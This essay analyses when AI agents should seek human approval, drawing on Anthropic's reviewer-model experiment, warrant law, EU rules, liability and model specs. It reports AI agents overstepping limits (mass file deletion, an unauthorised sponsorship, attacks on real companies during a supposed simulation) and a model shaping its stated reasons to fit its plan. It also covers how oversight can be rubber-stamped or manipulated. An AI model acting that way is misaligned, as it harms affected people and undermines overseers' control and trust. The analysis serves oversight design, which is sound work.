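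Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer model did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth, which could explain part of the decline.

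The testers added little to the reviewer model. It missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If their mistakes had been independent of the model's, they would have refused about 16. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the model alone.

The experiment has several limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making the reviewer model the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason than usual to be careful, though knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the results provide little evidence about commands that are harmful only because the user didn't want them. Users have an advantage in judging those commands because the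 reviewer model has to guess what the user meant.

Still, the difference is probably too large for these limits to reverse it for dangers of this kind. Even if real users caught three times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions where people approved commands by hand and 2.4 percent of those with the reviewer model.

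These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm happens in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of those with the reviewer model. About six manual sessions and about seven reviewer-model sessions would then include serious harm, so the reviewer model would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

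The users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends checking commands by hand for high-stakes changes to live systems, and users who follow this advice will do their most dangerous work in manual mode. Serious accidents would then be more common in manual mode even if both kinds of review were equally good.

### What an approval is worth

The earlier formula for when an agent should ask assumed a reviewer who is never wrong. Suppose instead that the reviewer approves every right action but catches only a share d of the wrong ones. As before, p is the probability that the action is right, B is the benefit if it is, H is the harm if it isn't, and c is the burden of asking. Asking is then worth

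pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)H − c

on average. This is better than acting without asking when

p < 1 − c/(dH),

and better than doing nothing when

p > ((1 − d)H + c) / ((1 − d)H + B).

With the earlier figures for deleting a branch (B = 1, H = 50 and c = 0.1), a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of wrong deletions is worth asking only if p is between about 0.980 and 0.985. For one who catches 89 percent, the range is about 0.86 to 0.998. Here is what each choice is worth on average:

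| Probability that the deletion is right | Delete without asking | Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | Ask a reviewer who catches 89% | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −4.10 | −3.52 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −1.55 | −1.31 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0 |

At 95 percent confidence, the agent should ask the better reviewer. If it only has the weaker one, it should leave the branch alone, because a yes from that reviewer means so little. The probability that an approved deletion is right is

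p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Approval from the weaker reviewer raises it from 95 to 95.7 percent, short of the 98 percent needed to delete the branch. Approval from the better reviewer raises it to 99.4 percent.

If d is below c(H + B)/(HB), or about 10 percent here, asking is never the best choice. In Anthropic's study, the testers' d fell to about 5 percent after 50 prompts. Under these assumptions, another prompt at that point wouldn't prevent enough harm to justify interrupting the user.

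At 99 percent confidence, deleting the branch has a slightly higher value in the table than asking the weaker reviewer. But an agent's own 99 percent is often unreliable, so this result doesn't justify abolishing review. Asking the better reviewer is worth 0.84 at that level, far more than either of those choices, so improving the review makes more sense.

The figures for d also come from clearly dangerous commands. A user who would miss a disguised upload might immediately notice the name of a branch that a colleague is working on. A company using the formula should measure d separately for each kind of action.

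### Why people stop reading

One cause is repetition. After 50 harmless prompts, a user has reason to expect that the next one will be harmless too. Rare problems are also harder to spot. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when one picture in 100 did. A coding agent's user probably sees a dangerous command even less often than that.

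Experience might make a reviewer faster without making the reviews worse. Utah judges spent about 13 seconds less on each approved application for each additional year on the bench. De Figueiredo and colleagues could not tell whether experienced judges had become more skilled or were just paying less attention.

Time pressure can also make approval a rubber stamp. The Utah judges on duty for search warrants also had to handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, sometimes at night. An agent's user is usually in the middle of other work, and the agent often can't continue until the user answers. Approving the action lets the agent continue immediately, but if the user refuses, they may have to work out what it should do instead.

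Most requests also present only one side. In court, the same officers make them repeatedly, so a judge may come to trust some officers and may not want to damage the relationship. A user likewise sees the agent's account of why a command is needed, and an agent that has been right all morning seems trustworthy.

Finally, people check less carefully when they think someone else will check too. In a Virginia survey from the 1970s, some judges felt that magistrates should generally issue warrants because a trial judge would examine the case later. But that later review rarely changes anything. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, defendants challenged physical evidence in fewer than 5 percent and succeeded in 0.69 percent. Something similar can happen when a user assumes that the company behind an agent blocks anything really dangerous, while the company assumes that the user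 reads the prompts.

Reviewers also seldom find out about their mistakes. The judges the Utah researchers talked to had no system for learning whether a search they approved had found anything. A user who mistakenly approves deleting a colleague's branch may not hear about it for weeks.

### Fewer and larger decisions

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. Suppose an agent would normally send 1,000 prompts, three of them dangerous. If software can safely allow 900 of the harmless ones, the user sees 100 prompts instead of 1,000, and one in 33 is dangerous instead of one in 333. Wolfe's experiment suggests that people would then notice more of the dangerous ones, although looking for a tool in a picture is quite different from reading a command.

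If the software wrongly allows one of the three dangerous commands, the user never gets the chance to refuse it.

Having the agent ask about larger decisions may help too. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that a person can approve 47 operations, each reasonable by itself, without considering where they lead.

The alternative to approving each command is to approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than commands, but they may just dislike the plan's design. Nobody has published a version of Anthropic's experiment with a harmful step planted in a plan. I expect people to do better with plans because there are fewer of them to review, but a bad step could be easier to miss on a page with 20 good ones.

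### Planted tests and audits

Planted errors can be a regular part of review as well as a way to study it. For example, airport X-ray machines sometimes add a picture of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag, and alert any screener who misses it.

A company could do the same with an agent's prompts, as long as approving a planted command never runs it. Ten such tests would usually be enough to tell the two reviewers in Anthropic's study apart, since one would catch about nine and the other one or two. The tests would also give reviewers the feedback they normally lack. They have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, or people will learn to spot only the tests. They also have to be rare enough that users don't give up on the agent.

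In an audit, someone re-examines a sample of past approvals. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest random audits of judges, partly because research on taxes has found that people take more care when they expect to be audited. The economist Benjamin Olken also found good evidence for audits when he studied village road building in Indonesia. When the government raised the chance of an audit from 4 to 100 percent, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points.

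However, that experiment was about theft, so its results may not apply to reviewers who make mistakes because they are tired. An audit also comes too late to save a branch that has already been deleted. Audits are most useful for finding which kinds of request people wrongly approve, so that the company can send those to a better reviewer.

Just showing reviewers their own record might help. Judges were shocked to learn that any review took less than a minute, and the researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate how long they spend. Experiments have found that people vote more and use less electricity when they learn how they compare with their neighbors, but the researchers knew of no such experiment with judges.

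A minimum review time is less promising. As de Figueiredo and colleagues point out, a timer delays the officer but can't make the judge read. A user would probably switch to another window until the button became active.

### An appointed opponent and reasons for approving

Since 2015, US law has required the intelligence court to appoint an outside expert in cases that raise a new or significant legal question, unless the court finds this inappropriate. The expert can make arguments that the government wouldn't. This addresses the problem of one-sided requests, but an expert who sees only the government's file can't point out what the government left out. In the Page case, someone would have had to look through the FBI's own records to find the omissions.

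People assigned to argue against a proposal may also be less useful than people who really disagree. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups came up with better solutions when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. An AI model told to oppose every deletion could have the same weakness, since users would soon learn to ignore objections that appear every time. A second model that checks for signs a branch is still in use should therefore interrupt the user only if it finds any.

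A system could also require reviewers to give a reason for approving. In Utah's system, a judge needs a reason only to refuse. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people followed bad advice from an AI less often when they had to think for themselves first, for example by choosing an answer before they saw the AI's. People liked the most effective designs least, so a company that wants happy users will be tempted to remove them.

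For branch deletions, the agent could show the list and ask the user to pick out any branches that someone changed in the past month. A user who isn't reading will get this wrong. A "Reason for approval" box would be easier to build but much less useful, since people would soon paste the same sentence into it every time. These checks take effort, which counts toward c in the formula, so they make sense only for a few serious decisions.

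Of these remedies, I think asking less often is the most promising, because it reduces the burden on users and probably improves their answers too. It should be combined with planted tests, since otherwise nobody will know whether users actually review the remaining prompts.

### What European law asks of human reviewers

Two European laws require human review of some automated systems, and both try to rule out a review that exists only on paper.

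Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, override or ignore its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

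For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. As with a second reviewer model, the second person adds little if both tend to make the same mistakes.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these rules. The EU has moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Most coding agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, so Article 14 would not apply to them.

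Huang criticizes Article 14 for requiring effective oversight without specifying whether someone must approve every operation or only the final outcome. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Being aware of automation bias may not help much, because people quickly get used to clicking yes.

The older law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 25, 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a loan refusal. There are exceptions, for example when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can usually demand that a human intervene.

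A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every decision, according to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018. If the employee routinely applies the computer's result without any actual influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. For the review to be more than "a token gesture", the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

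The EU's highest court went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. In such cases the score largely determines the outcome, even if an employee of the lender issues the refusal.

The test in the GDPR guidelines is whether the reviewer actually influences the result, which is close to the definition of rubber-stamp approval used here. If an agent recommends which loan applications to refuse, a log showing that an employee approved 10,000 of its recommendations would be poor evidence of such influence. The evidence would be much better if the employee had also rejected nine of ten bad recommendations that the company had planted.

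## When an agent may act first and answer for it afterwards

Even a reviewer who reads every request takes time, and some actions can't wait. Others hardly seem worth the wait, because they are easy to undo or because someone will pay for the damage if they go wrong. The argument for requiring approval first rests on four premises:

1. A wrong action may do harm that nobody can repair.
2. The people it would harm can't object in time.
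3. The agent is a poor judge of its own plan.
4. A reviewer judges better, at a bearable cost.

If all four are true of an action, the agent should get approval before taking it. But there is a good objection to each.

### Where the argument can fail

Most harm can be repaired or paid for. Bar-Gill and Friedman (2012) point out in *Taking Warrants Seriously* that the law generally favors remedies that come afterwards, because they save litigation costs and deal with what happened rather than what might have happened. A driver needs a license, but doesn't need a judge's approval for each trip. Waiting can also cause irreparable harm, for example when someone is bleeding.

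Prior approval often gives the people affected no chance to object either. A magistrate deciding whether to issue a warrant, for example, usually hears only from the police. Warning the owner of a branch before acting would give them a better chance to object than getting a reviewer's approval would.

An agent that judges its own plan badly might do better if it had to state its reasons first, even if no one reviewed them. Bar-Gill and Friedman think warrants are useful partly because an officer who has to explain a search may see that it is a bad idea. When Pittsburgh's police had to follow a rigid reporting scheme for searches, they conducted considerably fewer, and crime rates did not seem to change meaningfully. Stating reasons would probably help AI agents less, because a model can adjust its reasons to fit its plan, as Claude Mythos 5 did with its estimate of the risk.

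The weakest of the four claims is that a reviewer does better without the review being too burdensome, since people often approve requests without reading them. Ghanem argues that when there are many actions, approving each one catches fewer mistakes than auditing a sample of actions taken within well-chosen limits. But an audit can replace approval only where someone can still correct the mistake.

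These objections are strong for frequent actions that are easy to undo, but much weaker as an excuse for an agent that deletes the only copy of a stranger's work.

### What the law allows in an emergency

US police can enter a home without a warrant in exigent circumstances, meaning an emergency that leaves no time to get one. For example, someone inside may be badly hurt, or a suspect may be about to escape or destroy evidence.

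The latest ruling is the Supreme Court's *Case v. Montana* (2026). William Case told his former girlfriend on the phone that he was going to kill himself. She heard a click, then a pop, then nothing, and called the police. The officers knocked, shouted through an open window, and saw an empty holster and what looked like a suicide note. They went in about 40 minutes after arriving. Case came out from behind a closet curtain holding something that looked like a gun, and an officer shot him, but he survived.

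The Court upheld the entry. Officers need an "objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be. The Court rejected a test resembling reasonable suspicion, the standard for a street stop. It also declined to require probable cause, which it said belongs to criminal investigations.

Officers responding to an emergency may search no further than they reasonably need to deal with the danger and stay safe. In an earlier case, *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), police entered a man's house and took his guns after he had agreed to go to a hospital and left. The Court refused to give police a general license to enter homes as caretakers.

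Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that going in can make things worse. Case had threatened to shoot any officers who came, and had once apparently tried to provoke police into killing him. She suggested that officers consider phoning the person or calling in a trained negotiator first.

Justice Neil Gorsuch traced the exception to a common-law rule that lets private citizens enter someone's property to prevent serious physical harm. That rule fits an AI agent better than a rule for police does, since an agent has no public office. The rule doesn't protect a rescuer who has reason to know that the person doesn't want help. By the same reasoning, an agent whose user has said "leave that server alone" can't claim to be protecting the user by switching it off.

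### Emergencies of the agent's own making

Officers could avoid warrants altogether if they were free to create emergencies, and *Kentucky v. King* (2011) limits that freedom. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, officers chased a man who had sold crack cocaine outside an apartment complex, heard a door shut and noticed a strong odor. They knocked and announced themselves, heard movement that they took for people destroying evidence, and broke in.

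Kentucky's highest court held the search unlawful because the officers should have foreseen that knocking would have this effect. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. According to Justia's summary of *Kentucky v. King* (2011), the exception applies as long as the police didn't create the emergency by violating the Fourth Amendment or threatening to.

That rule seems too lenient for agents. Suppose a user lets an agent move a customer database overnight. At 4 a.m. it runs out of disk space and must either delete old backups or leave customers without service in the morning. The agent has broken no rule, but it could have checked the disk before starting, when there was still time to ask. Under Kentucky's foreseeability test, the agent would have no excuse. That test is better here because, without it, an agent could gain power by planning poorly.

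### A data leak at three in the morning

Suppose an agent that monitors a company's servers notices at 3 a.m. that one of them is sending customer records to an unknown address. It pages the engineer on call, who doesn't answer, and nobody else will be available for six hours. The agent can disconnect the server or wait.

Suppose a real leak does 10 units of harm an hour, and disconnecting the server stops the leak but does 2 units of harm an hour through lost service. Over six hours, waiting does 60 units of harm if the leak is real and none if the address belongs to a new backup service. Disconnecting does 12 units of harm in either case. The agent should therefore disconnect the server if the probability of a real leak is above 12/60, or 20 percent.

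Wiping the server would also stop the leak, but overnight it would achieve nothing more than disconnecting the server. If wiping destroys records worth 200, the total loss is 212, which is worse than waiting even if the leak is certainly real. An engineer can still wipe the server at nine o'clock, so the emergency justifies only disconnecting it until then.

Disconnecting a server sometimes does more harm. If a hospital uses it to check drug doses, an hour without it might do 20 units of harm, and the agent should wait even if it is certain about the leak. Reconnecting the server doesn't make up for the hours it was offline. Ghanem would require a person's approval before an agent isolates a live server, unless automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it.

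An attacker might also fake a leak to trick the agent into shutting the server down. Blocking the one unknown address would be a better first step if it works, since it disrupts less and gives the attacker less to gain.

Someone also has to decide whether there is an emergency. Police officers decide on the spot and a judge may review the decision later, but an agent trying to finish its task may be too ready to see an emergency. Ghanem proposes an "action envelope", in which an accountable person decides in advance which urgent actions the agent may take and within what bounds. All of these actions must be reversible within a time the organization can tolerate. The agent needs approval for anything outside the envelope, even if waiting means it will be too late to act.

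For the leak, the envelope could allow the agent to block an unlisted address or disconnect the server if customer data is going to that address and the engineer doesn't answer within ten minutes. The agent would not be allowed to delete anything or contact outsiders.

### Sorting actions by five properties

Most of an agent's actions aren't emergencies. Ghanem sorts actions by five properties:

- **Consequence:** how bad the harm is if the action is wrong.
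- **Reversibility:** whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it.
- **Time:** how long the decision can wait, compared with how long a competent person needs to review it.
- **Verifiability:** whether a check exists that doesn't depend on the model that is acting.
- **Exposure to manipulation:** whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important. The five answers together determine the most freedom an agent may have. This is how the rule would sort four everyday actions, none of them urgent:

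| Action | Consequence | Can someone undo it? | Independent check | Exposure to manipulation | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a code formatter | Low | Yes, immediately | Automatic tests | Low | Act freely |
| Delete a merged branch that the server keeps for a month | Low | Yes, if someone notices in time | The server's merge record | Low | Act within set limits, with audits afterwards |
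| Email a customer a binding price | High | No | The company's price list | Low | Act once a person approves |
| Pay an emailed invoice from a new supplier | High | Rarely | None | High | Advise a person, who decides and pays |

The invoice gets the strictest treatment because anyone can send one, and the agent has nothing to compare it with. If the company had its own record of the order, the agent could check the invoice against it and pay once a person approved.

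Actions can be sorted wrongly if the answers are wrong. Ghanem lets an accountable person decide what counts as "high" or "low", and that person could call a shared branch unimportant because it belongs to another team.

The rule also has a loophole, because it lets an agent take an urgent action without approval if the action is reversible *or* an independent check covers it. An agent could therefore take a serious, permanent action in a hurry, as long as the check passed. This conflicts with Ghanem's description of the envelope, in which every action is reversible. The description is safer, because a check can miss a crucial fact and still pass.

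### Letting a jury decide afterwards

The main alternative to prior approval is to let people act and hold them liable for the harm they do. Amar (1994) argues in *Fourth Amendment First Principles* that this is closer to what the Americans who wrote the amendment wanted.

At the time, someone whose house an officer had searched could sue for trespass, and a jury would decide whether the search was reasonable. A lawful warrant defeated the lawsuit, which is why people feared warrants, in Amar's account. An official on the government's payroll issued the warrant after hearing one side, and the warrant then kept the case from a jury that would have heard both. Juries could award large damages, as they did against the king's messengers in the 1760s. The governor of Massachusetts complained in 1761 that "a Custom house officer has no chance with a jury".

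Amar would therefore stop requiring warrants for searches in general and rely more on lawsuits, including lawsuits against the government itself. Oldham (2023), a federal appeals judge, points out that the common law also gave searching officers many immunities, so officers without a warrant may have been less exposed to lawsuits than Amar suggests.

Carol Steiker, another law professor, replied to Amar in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review*. She argued that the founders had no experience of modern professional police forces, so their reasons for distrusting warrants may not apply today. She also doubted that juries would protect people from the police, because average citizens are the most affected by crime and the most likely to approve when police go too far. And she defended the preference for warrants as a "triumph of rules over standards". An officer knows whether he has a warrant,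 but can only guess whether a jury will find a search reasonable.

Bar-Gill and Friedman, who side with warrants, add that the threat of damages doesn't deter police much. Officers rarely if ever pay damages themselves, because their employers usually do. Police departments often don't know how much lawsuits over their conduct cost, and taxpayers may be content to pay for tough policing. Even a clear wrong may bring no damages. In 2009, the Supreme Court condemned school officials' strip search of a student for painkillers but denied damages against them because the law had been unclear.

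Lawsuits protect even less against many of the things agents do. A programmer who loses a week's work to a colleague's agent is unlikely to sue. Amar's argument is still a useful warning about what approval should achieve. In a footnote, he raises the possibility of requiring a judge's approval without giving the officer immunity. Companies could likewise require approval for an agent's serious actions without excusing anyone from paying for the damage.

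### When approval protects the one who acted

US courts already let a magistrate's approval excuse some unlawful searches. Courts can normally exclude evidence that police obtained illegally. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), police searched several homes and cars under a warrant based on an informant's tip, and found evidence of drug dealing. The Supreme Court accepted that the warrant application had not shown probable cause, but let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had reasonably relied on the warrant. It reasoned that excluding the evidence would not deter the magistrate or the officers, who had acted in good faith.

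Tokson and Gentithes (2025), in *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception*, studied over 1,100 cases in which courts seriously considered excluding evidence. Courts applied the good faith exception in more than one in eight. In nearly 30 percent of the decisions that applied it, the court never ruled on whether the search was legal, so the police did not learn whether they could do it again. Tokson and Gentithes argue that the exception also encourages police to use new kinds of surveillance as much as they can before a court forbids them.

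The Court's reasoning has some appeal, because it would be harsh to punish an officer who did what the law requires by asking a magistrate and following the answer. But the good intentions of everyone involved do not help the person whose home was searched.

A user's click on "yes" is a poor reason to make the user bear the loss an AI agent causes, given that so few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a clearly dangerous command. If every click moved liability to the user, the company would also have a reason to show more prompts, including ones that nobody reads. It makes more sense to protect the employee who followed the approval process from blame, while the company still pays for the damage.

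### Who pays for an agent's mistake

*Acting with AI*, the liability paper from June 2026, offers a way to divide the cost between users and companies, starting with what the user and the agent were doing when things went wrong.

If the user controlled every step, the AI was just a tool, and the ordinary law on defective products applies. If the user set a goal and the agent chose how to reach it, the agent is more like an independent contractor, such as a builder whom a homeowner hires but doesn't supervise. The homeowner generally isn't liable for the builder's careless methods. An AI agent can't pay damages as a builder could, so the paper holds the company that developed or deployed it liable instead. If the agent abandoned the user's goal for one of its own, the user owes nothing and the developer is liable for a defective design.

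*Acting with AI* gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The paper treats the sponsorship as a method the agent chose, so the companies behind the agent may be liable if they set no spending cap and required no confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make payments.

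Courts would rely on the agent's log to see where the agent departed from the user's plan. The company that might have to pay usually keeps that log, so the paper proposes letting courts count missing or selective records against whoever controlled them. A 2025 California law, AB 316, already prevents companies and users from escaping liability just by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

If an agent is treated like a contractor, a user who gives careful instructions about how to do a job controls more of the agent's methods, and so may take on more liability than one who says "get me into Davos" and leaves the rest to the agent. That would discourage the instructions that prevent accidents. Making users share the blame when they knowingly give blanket authority helps, but many users won't realize how much authority they have given.

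### Whether liability can deter an AI agent

An AI agent owns nothing, so a court can't make it pay. Losing a lawsuit wouldn't change its behavior either, unless someone retrained it or altered its instructions. Liability therefore has to influence the people who can make those changes. They are in a better position to change an agent's behavior than a police chief is to change how officers behave, since a software update can reach every copy of the agent by the next day.

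But a company will be careful only about harm it expects to pay for. With the earlier figures of 50 for a lost branch and 0.1 for a question, an agent should delete without asking only if it is more than 99.8 percent sure. Suppose the company pays for just one lost branch in five, because the other owners never find out what happened or don't complain. A lost branch then costs the company 10 on average, and the threshold falls to 99 percent. The company would save money by letting its agent take five times as much risk as it should.

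Deterrence fails if the company has no money. *Acting with AI* accepts that its approach doesn't help victims in that case, and suggests compulsory insurance or a compensation fund. Insurers could charge less for agents with spending caps and good logs. But if the price doesn't depend on such precautions, an insured company has less reason to take them.

### Many small actions that add up

Lawsuits and approvals both deal with actions one at a time, so they can miss harm that many actions cause together. For example, if 300 agents at a company each send the same database engineer five sensible questions a day, the engineer gets 1,500 questions a day.

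Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, describe a similar problem in policing. An officer must have grounds for each search, but so many minor acts are crimes, and police have so much data, that it is becoming easy to find grounds to search almost anyone. Requiring grounds then does little to limit the number of searches. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson propose capping the number of searches and seizures a police department may carry out in a given period. A department could save unused searches for later or ask the city council for more, and the cap would rise automatically in a real emergency.

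A cap suits agents well because software can count its own actions. It also limits the damage from mistakes nobody anticipated. The agent that followed pointers into a developer's real files was supposed to delete about 7,300 files and deleted about 55,500. A cap of 7,500 would have prevented about 48,000 of those deletions, though the agent might still have destroyed some real files before reaching it.

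The cap should be set in files rather than commands, because a single command can delete a whole folder. It should also cover all of a company's agents together, because 300 agents that each stay under their own limit can still overwhelm one engineer.

A cap will sometimes stop a good action only because the agent has already reached its limit. The agent can then ask for a higher cap, and a person who sees that it has already deleted 7,500 files has good reason to look closely. The agent shouldn't be able to raise the cap itself by declaring an emergency. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's automatic increases work best when they depend on something the police don't control, such as the crime rate. Similarly, an agent's cap could rise when a separate monitoring system confirms an attack.

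## What published rules for AI models require before they act

Caps and monitoring systems limit an agent from the outside. AI companies also write rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them, so that an agent will hold back even where no outside limit would stop it.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its rules, called the Model Spec, around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it did so because models now take more consequential actions and need judgment in situations their instructions don't address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. However, a few of the changes matter for agents.

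Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026, with Claude itself as the main intended reader. Microsoft AI followed in September with a 37-page draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft has not yet trained models on the draft and intends it to guide development from 2027.

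### When the request is vague

OpenAI's 2025 version warns about a model deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." This mistake is very close to the case of the old branches.

In an ordinary conversation, that version lets a model make a safe guess at an unclear request and state its assumptions. An agent has to be more careful and, when it doesn't know what the user wants, keep any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding as small as it can. In one example, a user asks for help unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting six months of promotional email. The approved response is to offer a list of the newsletters first, and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. Archiving tidies the inbox almost as well and the user can reverse it, though it may seem overcautious when the user has plainly asked for deletion.

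*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists several rules that the 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds about what an agent may infer from the past. A model should not turn a single request into a lasting preference unless the user asks it to, and it should keep what the user said separate from what it has concluded. An agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying one whose bank details have changed. This is a sensible limit on a standing permission, because changed bank details are a common sign of fraud and a program can detect them.

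Mowshowitz also quotes a passage that bars a model from treating its prediction of a user's decision as the user's actual decision. An agent that deletes a branch because its user approved 99 of the last 100 deletions would break this rule, even if its prediction is accurate.

Anthropic gives more weight to the time lost by waiting. Its constitution says that stopping for a human can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as sending a question and doing something else in the meantime, or making a choice that is easy to see and reverse. Pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. This roughly matches what the comparison of the downsides of asking and acting recommends, though Anthropic leaves Claude to judge which actions are destructive.

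### When nobody can undo the action

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model planning an irreversible step should try to prepare for failure. It can make a backup, do a dry run, or record what it did and how to reverse it. It should also prefer changes it can undo itself over ones the user would have to undo. A backup would probably have made several of the accidents described earlier harmless.

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody outside the company can override a root-level rule, but a user can explicitly override a user-level one. In October 2026, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports a Claude model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit.

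That is probably right for the user's own files. But the 2025 rule also told models to disturb people other than the user as little as possible, and a user who wants to delete a colleague's branch should not be the one to waive that protection. Other root-level rules still apply, including those on breaking the law and exposing private information, but those two do little for a colleague who has lost a week of unfinished work.

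One rule that stayed at the root level requires a model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task is described as a simulation or looks like one. If this rule had applied to Claude, describing the security exercises as simulated would not have justified attacking real companies. Mowshowitz points out that the wording is odd, since an action's direct effects should count as real too.

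### When the task can't be finished within its limits

OpenAI's 2025 version requires an agent and its user to share a clear understanding of what the agent may do, called a scope of autonomy. It covers the smaller goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user will accept, and when the agent must stop and ask. For example, when a user tells an agent to book everything for a trip to London, the agent replies with a proposal that includes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and books nothing until the user agrees. A budget like that would have kept Sebastian Heyneman's agent from committing him to a sponsorship in Davos while he slept.

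An agent that can't finish within the agreed scope must always ask for a wider one, even when the extra step seems to be in the user's interest. The permission expires, and any subagents must work within the same scope. The 2026 version adds that a model may not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly.

Anthropic says that when Claude meets an obstacle, such as a failed test or a refused permission, it should watch for reasoning that conveniently lets it finish, and be especially careful about concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply or that the situation isn't real. Claude may report that the task can't be done as specified. Microsoft's draft code more bluntly requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and ranks human control above finishing, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human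 Control* (September 2026).

All three companies want the agent that failed a pre-check to stop, not run the command again with the check switched off. They differ more in method. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the gap has widened. Character may help in situations that no rule anticipated, but fixed rules seem safer for consequential actions because an auditor can more easily check whether an agent stayed under $4,000 than whether it acted wisely.

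### Why stopping needs weaker grounds

An agent that deletes a branch without instructions takes the decision away from the user, so it needs evidence that the deletion is wanted and harmless. Reasonable doubt about either is usually enough to justify declining, because if the agent is wrong, the user can still explain, delete the branch personally or find another tool.

Anthropic's constitution holds uninstructed behavior to a higher standard than instructed behavior. It compares a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments without being asked with one who does so on the client's instructions. Both have done something wrong, but the first is more to blame.

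The difference in the evidence needed can be very large. Suppose an agent that prepares a company's payments sees invoices suggesting that the manager it works for is stealing, and let q be the probability that this is true. If the agent carries on and the manager is guilty, the theft does 10 units of harm. If it declines, a guilty manager finds another way half the time, so the average harm is 5. An innocent manager loses 1 unit to the delay. Declining is better than carrying on when

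5q + (1 − q) < 10q,

which is true when q is above 1/6, or about 17 percent.

The agent could also email the police. Suppose that this would certainly stop a theft, but would do 100 units of harm to an innocent manager, who might lose a job and a reputation. Reporting is then better than declining only when

100(1 − q) < 5q + (1 − q),

so q has to be above 99/104, or about 95 percent. Between 17 and 95 percent, the agent should refuse to make the payments and leave the police out of it. The figures are invented, but the gap will be wide whenever a false accusation does much more harm than a delay.

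### When declining does harm

Stopping is a poor default once an agent has started something that is dangerous to leave half done. For example, an agent moving a customer database may have copied half the records and redirected half the customers. If it then develops doubts and stops, neither copy is complete. It should raise its doubts and plan a safe place to stop before it starts. OpenAI's 2025 rules similarly require a model to plan for a sudden shutdown before it takes irreversible steps.

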